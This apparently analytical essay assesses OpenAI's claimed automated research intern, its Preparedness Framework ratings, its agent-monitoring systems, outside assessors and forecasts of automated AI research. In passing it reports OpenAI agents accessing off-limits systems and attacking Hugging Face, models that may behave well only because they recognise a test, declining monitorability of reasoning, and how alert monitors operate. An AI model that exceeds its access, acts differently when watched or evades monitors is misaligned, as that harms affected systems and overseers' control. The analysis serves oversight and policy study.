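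Astra already has this problem. OpenAI's safety document for the model, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought can be monitored compared with earlier models. Pachocki does not discuss whether design changes contributed, or whether models have picked up facts about monitoring from their training text. The answer matters because a laboratory can change a model's design more easily than it can stop its models from becoming more capable.

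Pachocki also calls Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July. OpenAI reports that in a simulated version of the July test, run without the usual cyber safeguards, Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 per cent of cases and Astra never did. This is some evidence for the claim, but an agent could pass such a test because it respects the limits or because it recognises that it is being tested. Its written reasoning is one of the best ways to tell which is true, so Astra's result is harder to interpret than the same result from a model that is easier to monitor.

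OpenAI's new monitors use more than the model's written reasoning. According to OpenAI, simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, which also examine its actions. Examining actions can reveal that an agent is copying private files even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it. But actions give less warning than reasoning, because a plan may appear in the reasoning hours before the agent acts on it.

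Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants laboratories' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory standards, and says OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own "as needed". The essay appeared nine days after OpenAI restarted its large RL run. It gives no measurement that would trigger such a decision, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept this promise.

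### Whether the argument for defence is circular

Pachocki still wants to keep training much smarter models for defence, reasoning that Kahn calls circular. The best reply is that the danger also comes from other developers' models. OpenAI expects many of these, including openly available ones, to become as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, hospitals and power companies would need protection even if OpenAI stopped training tomorrow. Pachocki believes there is now a short period in which the best available models can help to secure critical systems before attackers have equally good ones. This argument is not circular, but it depends on defenders getting the best models first and using them in time.

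The events of July weaken this reply. The attacking agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring hacking skills partly to decide which safeguards its models needed. Hugging Face's security team had begun to contain the attack with its own open-source models before OpenAI got in touch. So a developer's own safety testing created the danger, and the defender did not need the most advanced model to respond. A single case cannot show what will work against stronger attackers, but it does show that defence takes more than having the smartest model.

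Pachocki writes that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. He recommends steering automated research towards alignment and monitoring, while coordinating to slow development where those fall behind. In support, he points out that past advances in safety often came from general progress in AI. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. But he now expects further progress to make that method less reliable, so the example also counts against his argument.

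The need for defence is a reason to give trusted defenders early access to a strong model such as Astra. It does not by itself justify automating AI research as fast as possible, because an automated researcher speeds up work on new capabilities as well as on protection. To justify that, OpenAI would have to show that its agents help alignment research at least as much as they help everything else. Its figures on agent use do not separate alignment research from other work.

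### What human direction amounts to

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for about a full day for every day a researcher worked. Nobody can read everything such agents do. The decisions that OpenAI says people still make are important, but a person can make all of them without seeing any of the commands the agents ran.

Other AI systems do most of the monitoring of OpenAI's agents, so people intervene mainly in cases that a monitor has flagged. OpenAI aims for the monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, they page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says it eventually wants the system to shut down severe cases automatically.

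This can work only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a company's agents run for 25,000 hours a day, roughly what 1,000 researchers would generate at the August rate, and a monitor raises one serious false alarm per 1,000 hours. That makes 25 false alarms a day, or more than 12 hours of staff time at half an hour each. If a real emergency occurs once per 100,000 hours, responders will see one every four days, among about 100 false alarms, and may well dismiss it too. Doubling the agents' running time doubles the number of alarms, unless the monitors improve.

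Monitors of this kind are designed to detect unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. They are not designed to detect that an agent changed two settings when the researcher asked it to change one, so the researcher has to check the work. Reading the agent's final report is quick but relies on the agent's own account. Comparing the settings of the two runs takes longer but would catch this error. Repeating the whole experiment would catch more errors but use up much of the time and computing power that delegation had saved.

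A sensible researcher will check some results much more carefully than others. A plot for a group meeting needs little review, but a result that determines which method goes into a core training run should be repeated independently, because an error there affects everyone's work for months. Human direction is meaningful if people decide in advance which results need careful checking and have time to do it, rather than approving whatever arrives because ten more reports are waiting.

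The weakness in May was different. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' unauthorised activity, but the warning did not lead to a timely response. Having more people watching would have solved that problem only if one of them had understood what the activity meant and had the authority to stop the runs.

### When each agent looks after its own part

Teams of agents can fail in a similar way. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

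No program could meet both the safety and cost requirements. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The cost limit allowed at most 14 treatments, enough for half the sepsis cases. Catching 27 cases would have cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the experiment measured whether teams chose differently from a single agent.

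Teams generally built less safe programs than single agents did, but the gap varied widely. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will make a better team, or that a model will behave well in a group because it does so alone.

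The main explanation for the safety gap in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a shared problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The pattern was similar in the recommender task but explained the gap less well.

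Some obvious remedies were unreliable. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but not others. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the code.

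Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and agents rather than people supervised the work. The tasks also forced a conflict between safety and cost that many research projects do not have. Even so, the set-up resembles a researcher's agent dividing an experiment among subagents. One subagent edits the training code, another prepares the data and a third compares the results. Each can do its part as instructed and the overall comparison can still be unfair, which a researcher who reviews the three parts separately may miss.

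OpenAI's response to the July incident includes clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules give particular people the kind of authority the safety lead had in the study. Research teams could do the same for ordinary experiments by making one person responsible for checking the combined result before anyone builds on it. In the training-schedule example, that person would compare the full settings of both runs and find that an agent had halved the number of examples in only one of them, even if every subagent had reported its own part as correct.

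## Which thresholds and outside checks apply

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework creates obligations for the company, whereas meeting the research intern goal did not. The framework, under which OpenAI rated Astra's hacking skills Critical, includes a category called AI self-improvement, which covers a model's ability to speed up AI research.

### What High and Critical mean

The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model counts as High in self-improvement if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a pace of improvement, sustained for several months, at which a new generation of model takes a fifth as long as in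 2024. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. For self-improvement, OpenAI must have strong security controls at the High threshold, and at the Critical threshold it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it explained how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union.

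Kwa's simplest model of researcher uplift gives a rough size for the effect High describes. Suppose a researcher in 2024 spent half the day coding and half on other work. If an assistant who codes equally well now codes all day, the researcher can spend the whole day on the other work. Both kinds of work double, so researcher uplift is two. With the same computing power, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

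If OpenAI's code output has risen eightfold, the same model gives an uplift of 2.8, or about 1.6 after Rush's discounts for wordy and low-value code. OpenAI could therefore be above or below the High threshold by this measure.

The fivefold speed-up that defines Critical looks much further away, though perhaps not as far as the phrase "fully automated" suggests. Under Greenblatt's formula, reaching it with constant computing power would require an uplift of about 19. If computing power has tripled each year since 2024, the ninefold increase alone would make progress 2.7 times as fast, and an uplift of about three would be enough to reach the threshold. Improvements have probably become harder to find since then, which would raise the required uplift again. Still, a laboratory could come near the threshold largely by buying chips, because the comparison with 2024 does not separate the effect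 of more computing power from that of AI assistance.

### How OpenAI rated its models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra below High in self-improvement. OpenAI published the rating three days before it announced the intern.

| Category | Astra's rating | Outside group that tested this ability |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Irregular |
| Biological and chemical | High | SecureBio |
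| AI self-improvement | Below High | None named |

OpenAI used five self-improvement tests that it had introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol. The one most relevant to the intern claim consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. These bugs had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 per cent, or 32 of the 41. That was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High, and Sol scored lower still.

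This result supports the intern claim better than most of the figures in the September post. The bugs came from actual research, their solutions were known, and researchers knew how much effort the fixes took because they had done the work. But debugging suits agents unusually well because it often involves searching through a lot of code and logs. A single score for the whole set also does not show how Astra did on the bugs that took days.

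The test has only 41 problems, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. OpenAI would need a larger set to distinguish a model slightly below the threshold from one slightly above it.

Two other tests concern training. In the first, the agent tries to shorten the training of a small language model on a single chip. The best human solution cuts the time by 72 per cent. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI notes that this does not show it can design and run training at the scale of the company's main models. In the second, the agent has five hours to improve an existing model. The agent scores zero if the model gets no better and one if the model matches a version that professionals have trained to follow instructions. The remaining tests cover writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware and competing in 72 machine learning competitions.

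All five tests measure what a model can do on a set task, but the High threshold concerns how much it helps every researcher. A model could do well on all of them and add little to research because there are too few chips to run more experiments. It could also fail at the hardest bugs and still help each researcher as much as an engineer would. OpenAI had internal data on agents' use and success when it rated Astra, but its published case for the rating relies on the tests. Using that data to estimate how much the model helps researchers would address the threshold more directly.

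### Whether OpenAI can have an intern and stay below High

The two positions are consistent. An intern is more junior than a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI's definition of the intern sets no success rate. The High threshold also refers to every researcher, while agent use at OpenAI is very uneven. Some of the heaviest users may already have had the equivalent of an engineer's help, even if the median researcher did not.

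The gap between the two standards may be small, though. OpenAI's intern does some tasks that would take a skilled researcher days, and a company whose researchers all had such help would be close to what High describes. OpenAI says that agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research, but it has not published an estimate of how far this falls short of the acceleration a mid-career assistant would provide.

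OpenAI decides both questions, but its incentives differ between them. Announcing an intern attracts attention and investors, while a High rating brings obligations. For Astra, a High rating would probably have added little burden, because its Critical rating in cybersecurity already required the company's strictest safeguards. OpenAI would have a much stronger incentive to underrate a model near the Critical threshold in self-improvement, because a Critical rating would require it to stop development.

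Such thresholds are hard to apply from outside, as the cybersecurity category shows. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain "how this threshold works". Six weeks later OpenAI rated a different model, Astra, Critical, which shows that it is willing to use its highest rating. But outsiders had an actual break-in to judge by, and a gradual speed-up in research would give them much less evidence.

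### Who reviews the ratings

The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. A safety committee on the nonprofit side of OpenAI can also delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally done so twice and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The campaign finds this encouraging but doubts that the nonprofit supervises the company as independently as it should.

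Neither body can replace an outside test. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* pointed out that self-improvement was the only category in GPT-5.5's safety document without an external evaluator. The same was true of Astra's safety document. The essay proposes that independent bodies, rather than the laboratories, decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. These bodies would need access to internal data to judge this well, because the High threshold depends on how researchers work as well as on what a model can do.

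Outside evaluators have gradually gained more freedom to publish. In June, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its unedited chain of thought for testing, but OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about the tests. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, but they could redact their own information or withdraw without anyone being told.

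### What OpenAI's embedded assessors may examine

On 12 September, six days after the intern announcement, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company then set out what it wanted from them in four areas and seven principles, including time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

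| Assessor | Agreed subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help OpenAI find and fix problems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a further test of its monitors |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception |

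The agreed subjects do not include measuring research automation, so the assessors will not check the 3.1 agent-workdays, the success rates or the claim that OpenAI has a research intern. Their work concerns the control of OpenAI's models, which is a separate but equally important question. Apollo's work is the most relevant to the intern, because it will examine, among other claims, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

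The arrangements differ in length and audience. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

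OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it has either a formal statement from OpenAI or independent confirmation. If OpenAI refuses to provide the statement, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but there is little reason to delay a corrected success rate.

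Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

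The critics are right that this is not employee-like access. Casual conversations matter particularly for research automation because they could reveal that people quietly repair agents' work or that a team inflates its experiment count by splitting up runs. Mowshowitz also concludes that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise, although he welcomes the pilot and considers all four organisations credible.

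OpenAI could add the intern claim to a later phase with modest extra work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors take a specific claim by the developer and try to verify or refute it. A suitable claim would be that agents usually complete well-defined three-day tasks with a moderate number of corrections. An assessor could draw 100 such tasks at random, inspect the results and ask the researchers how much they had to fix. At half a day per task, this would take 50 workdays, about a tenth of the workdays Apollo's six people have in four months.

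### What METR was able to check at Anthropic

Anthropic has already allowed the kind of outside measurement that OpenAI lacks. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team studied test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

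METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Many of the tasks have clear answers, so progress may be slower on less clear-cut work.

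If the pace of research doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI assistance alone would have made research 1.8 times as fast, assuming that the contributions simply add up. If the pace rose to only 1.4 times its earlier level, the same share would make research about 1.3 times as fast. These figures are close to the results for Anthropic from Kwa's central estimate and from Rush's more sceptical one.

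METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important ones. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence, but they no longer have to rely on Anthropic's alone.

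METR used this access to question Anthropic's own rating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. OpenAI's rating of Astra has had no comparable review. A reviewer might well agree that Astra is below High, but the Anthropic case shows that a careful outsider can reach a different view from the same internal data.

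In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's agreement with METR covers alignment and monitoring, so METR currently has a much better basis for judging research acceleration at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

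### Proposals to make reporting compulsory

OpenAI argues that the law should require it and other AI companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly. It promises to keep publishing such data even without a law, while protecting security and proprietary information. The value of a legal requirement would depend partly on whether it set common measures. Companies now report different ones, such as agent hours, the share of code written by AI or an index of model capabilities. If each company could still choose its own, nobody could compare their progress.

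A useful rule would require a few common measures, such as success rates by task length and the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability. An outside assessor with access to the records could check the figures and publish the result, even if the company had to keep some of the data secret.

Other proposals would slow research as well as measure it. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, leaders of the main laboratories backed a call for pacing that would start with embedded evaluators.

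In November, Dario Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier labs would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on site, and the government could block risky training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not want a general pause.

The waiting period would slow a laboratory only slightly while AI contributed little to research, but considerably once a feedback loop had begun. Suppose a laboratory produces a much stronger model every six months, and each makes research 20 per cent faster than the one before. With a 90-day wait, researchers use the older model for half of each cycle and get about 8 per cent less done than they would without the wait. If each new model doubles the pace of research instead, they get 25 per cent less done.

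If Willison is right that OpenAI's researchers began using Astra in late July, a wait of this length would have delayed them until late September or October. Researchers would still use older models during the wait, much as OpenAI's teams moved their work to other models in August. A laboratory could also partly avoid the rule by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, none "much stronger" than the last. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each new model with the strongest one that had already completed its wait, rather than with the most recent.

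### The objection of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The worry is reasonable, because large laboratories can easily pay for risk assessments and evaluators, but smaller competitors might struggle to. Anthropic also has more experience than most companies with the kind of outside review the plan would require, so its rivals would have to do more to comply.

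Supporters can reply that the plan applies only to frontier laboratories and would restrict Anthropic too. The wait would most disadvantage the company with the strongest model, which would have to leave its best tool unused while competitors caught up. It would be odd for a market leader to seek such a rule if its only aim were to protect its lead. Still, incumbents could benefit if the rules made it expensive for new companies to become frontier developers, and a wait in one country would not bind developers elsewhere.

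If the leading companies decide what counts as "frontier" or "much stronger", they can choose thresholds that suit their own release schedules. An independent body could set the thresholds instead and exempt companies with far less computing power than the leaders. The objection is weakest against compulsory reporting, which would not prevent anyone from building a model. OpenAI produced its September figures without being legally required to, so the work is evidently manageable for a large laboratory. A published success rate is also as useful to competitors as to regulators.

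## Scoring the 2026 deadline and judging the March 2028 goal

At DevDay, Altman presented the research intern as a prediction that had come true. OpenAI did announce the system in September 2026, the month it had named in October 2025. How much credit the company deserves for the forecast depends on what it originally committed to.

### What makes a forecast scorable

To score a forecast, people need to know before the result comes in when to check it, what counts as success, how confident the forecaster was and who will judge the outcome. In October 2025 OpenAI gave a date but did not define "intern". Pachocki described one in more detail the following spring, but the company published its formal definition only when it announced success. It never stated a probability, and it judged the outcome itself.

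The missing probability makes the forecast hard to score. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. If the intern arrived on time, a forecast of 80 per cent would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while a forecast of 30 per cent would score 0.49, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50 per cent. Altman said "plausible", which could mean either 30 or 80 per cent.

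OpenAI could have done what Ajeya Cotra did in a forecast the same winter. On 14 January 2026, she predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure on its software tasks by the end of the year. She started from a horizon of about five hours and gave a range of outcomes with a probability for each (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Cotra, January 2026 |
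|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2026 | End of 2026 |
| Test | None beyond the word "intern" | Task length at which the best model succeeds half the time |
| Probability | "Plausible" | 20% below 15 hours, 50% below 24, 80% below 40 |
| Judge | OpenAI | METR, where Cotra now works |

By early March, Cotra thought her numbers were much too low, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Her forecast was precise enough for her to see this ten months before the deadline, which is a large advantage. But METR's margin of error for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the gap between Cotra's 15 and 40, so even a forecast that meets every condition can be hard to score once the measurements become this imprecise.

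Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for grading its own work. That is a fair criticism of the judging, but it doesn't show that the grade was wrong, and at least the length of the tasks was public months before the deadline.

### Targets and forecasts

The October statement was also a target. The Marketing AI Institute's *How OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Researcher Could Reshape the Economy* described both dates as "bold internal goals", which is close to how Altman put it at the time. Unlike a forecaster, a company can influence whether it meets its target by moving people and chips to the project. It can also redefine the target to match what it has built by the deadline.

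Meeting a target is therefore stronger evidence that a company can organise itself and build things than that it can forecast accurately. A company may also sensibly set a target it thinks it will probably miss, since a hard target can speed up the work. So if OpenAI had missed its September 2026 deadline, that alone would not have shown that its leaders had misjudged the technology.

### What outsiders expected

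The day after the livestream, The Information called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction" in an article with a headline about how realistic the 2028 timeline was. Pachocki gave specific dates, but he described the event loosely enough that people later disagreed over the word "intern".

Researchers had been expecting something like this. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from leading laboratories, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, just before OpenAI's announcement. Seventeen described a path on which AI first helps with programming and then works increasingly independently. In the middle stage, AI handles parts of a research project on its own while people set the overall direction, which is a good description of an intern. Four of the 25 expected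 agents to progress from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more.

Academics in the study were more sceptical than laboratory staff that automation would later set off explosive progress. The sample was not representative, because the study sought out people who had worked on the subject and only 25 of the 182 invited agreed to take part. Still, OpenAI's intern goal set an ambitious date for a step that many specialists already thought was coming.

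Prediction markets, where traders buy and sell shares in possible outcomes, had asked a similar question earlier. On Manifold, which uses play money, the market Manifold's *AI for AI 1* asked when an AI would manage "intern-level" machine learning engineering. Its creator listed what such a system should do:

- turn a paper into a rough working program
- try out different settings for an existing model
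- plot the results
- compare two algorithms
- avoid beginner's mistakes, such as testing a model on its own training data

The list excluded new algorithms, complicated training across many chips and performance optimisation. By 2026 the leading models were already good at optimisation.

The option for the start of 2025 resolved "no". Traders then put the probability at 75 per cent for the start of 2026 and 78 per cent for the start of 2027. A three-point gap makes little sense as a forecast of a full year of technological progress. It probably reflects thin trading and doubt about how the creator would rule, since the creator had warned that the decision would be somewhat subjective.

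The same problem appeared after OpenAI's announcement. The forecasting service FutureSearch estimated a 43 per cent chance that the announcement had met one of the service's milestones. The uncertainty was about the wording, because the milestone required a system described as "autonomous" and OpenAI had described one that works under human direction.

### How much the announcement should change anyone's mind

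Bayes' theorem gives a way to work this out. Suppose that before September a reader thought it equally likely that OpenAI's agents would pass or fail a fair test. The test might be to complete most well-defined three-day tasks with a moderate number of corrections. Suppose also that OpenAI would declare success 95 per cent of the time if its agents could pass. Let f be the chance that it would declare success even if they would fail. Once OpenAI has declared success, the probability that the agents would really pass is:

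P(pass, given the declaration) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × f)

| Chance of declaring success if the agents would fail (f) | Probability that they would pass, after the declaration |
|---|---|
| 10%, as with a strict outside judge | 90% |
| 40% | 70% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 95% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the reader learns nothing, because OpenAI would have made the same announcement whether the agents succeeded or failed. The number of agent-workdays, the token bills and the keynote speakers' confidence are evidence only if they would have been different had the agents failed.

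Nobody knows the true value of f. The loose definition and the publicity value of meeting the deadline both raise it. But Altman had said in advance that OpenAI might fail and had admitted to missing earlier goals, and a plainly false claim could have embarrassed the company in front of its own researchers. A value between 40 and 80 per cent seems reasonable, which makes the announcement alone weak evidence.

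OpenAI also published success rates, which can count as separate evidence. If a reader at 58 per cent thinks those rates are twice as likely if the agents would pass as if they would fail, the odds double and the probability rises to 73 per cent. The data on what the agents completed should change the reader's estimate more than the declaration did.

The announcement should change a reader's estimate for March 2028 even less. Suppose the reader gave OpenAI a 30 per cent chance of building a real automated researcher by then. If OpenAI was on course to do so, the chance that it would announce an intern in 2026 was, say, 95 per cent. That chance was still, say, 80 per cent if OpenAI was going to be years late, because agents could already carry out some experiments in 2025. The announcement therefore raises the reader's estimate from 30 to only 34 per cent. It is weaker evidence because OpenAI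 did not fix a test in advance. Passing a hard outside test that slower companies fail half the time would have raised the estimate to 45 per cent.

### What an automated AI researcher would add

TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes the original goal for the 2028 system, which was to deliver larger research projects "autonomously". By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a system that works "under human supervision". The two descriptions can be compatible, since professors supervise doctoral students who work largely alone. But Pachocki had also described the intern as mostly autonomous, and the formal definition left that out, so the wording of the 2028 goal is worth watching.

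A system that handled whole projects would have to do three things that people still do for the intern. It would have to choose what to investigate, or at least break a broad aim into questions worth answering. It would have to judge whether a surprising result was a discovery, an accident or a bug. And it would have to keep a project on course for weeks, which includes dropping approaches that don't work.

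These abilities depend on one another. In the training-schedule experiment, an intern compares the two schedules it has been given. An automated researcher might be told to make training cheaper, find that the order of the data matters more than the schedule, and spend the rest of the month studying data order. If it misjudged the early result, all the work that followed would be wasted, and there might be no supervisor watching closely enough to notice.

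### Tests for March 2028

An outside assessor could test the agent on long projects by drawing 50 at random from those OpenAI's teams planned to start anyway. Each should be long enough to take a skilled researcher about a month, or 160 working hours. The agent would receive the aim and a fixed budget for tokens and chips, and nobody would correct it until it had finished, though staff could stop it for safety reasons. A project would succeed if researchers accepted the result and a second team could reproduce it. Abandoned projects would count as failures. A reasonable pass mark is half the projects. With a sample of 50, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way.

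An agent's judgement of results is easier to test, because the assessor can plant the errors. The assessor could give the agent 100 finished experiments, half of them with a hidden flaw such as a setting that differs between two runs. The assessor would count how many flaws the agent found and how many sound experiments it wrongly rejected, then give the same set to experienced researchers.

Testing how well the agents choose research questions takes the most work. Agents and people could each propose projects, and OpenAI could run a random selection without telling the staff who proposed each one. Most research ideas fail, so the comparison would need many projects. If one in ten human ideas works and one in five agent ideas works, the assessor would need about 200 from each side to detect the difference reliably. Running that many is practical only for small experiments, and some ideas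 that work on small models fail on large ones.

Existing prediction markets offer useful rules for judging. In Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three judges, agreed in advance, settle a $1,000 bet by examining the top 20 AI research papers of December 2026. For each paper, they ask whether an agent received a single high-level goal and then carried out the research itself, starting with the literature review. Traders put the chance at 11 per cent. The test has a fixed sample and independent judges, but a laboratory's best work may never appear in a paper. It also lets a person supply the question, so it is easier than a test that requires the agent to choose its own.

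The Manifold market *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* depends on a test that OpenAI itself reports, and it resolves as ambiguous if no results for 2026 appear. Whoever judges the 2028 goal should likewise decide beforehand how to score it if OpenAI reports nothing.

A 2028 announcement can be checked against OpenAI's ratings under its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI announced an automated researcher while still rating its models below High in self-improvement, it would need a good explanation for the mismatch.

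### How far agents are from a month of work

In August 2025, METR (2025) wrote that agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade" if trends held. The time horizon has grown quickly since then. The table shows when agents would succeed unaided at half of all 160-hour tasks, starting from either METR's time horizon of 12 hours in March 2026 or the roughly 2.5 hours that OpenAI's internal success rates imply for October.

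| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 12 hours | June 2027 | May 2028 |
| OpenAI researchers' requests, about 2.5 hours | October 2028 | April 2030 |

Only one of these dates falls before the deadline. For agents to complete half of ordinary month-long requests by March 2028, the length of request they can handle would have to double about every 12 weeks from October 2026.

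OpenAI's data suggest that the seven-month rate is too slow. In October agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they can complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, though some of that may come from researchers choosing more suitable work. All four dates also assume that a month of research is just a longer version of a day of programming, so they are too early if judgement improves more slowly than coding.

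### What other forecasters are dating

Published forecasts of automated AI research differ by more than 20 years, partly because they predict different events. The best-known early one is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company has automated most of its AI research by mid-2027 and is progressing ten times as fast as it otherwise would. It then creates a superhuman AI researcher.

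Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the numerical predictions in their AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The group's own forecasts have moved a good deal. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the spring, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

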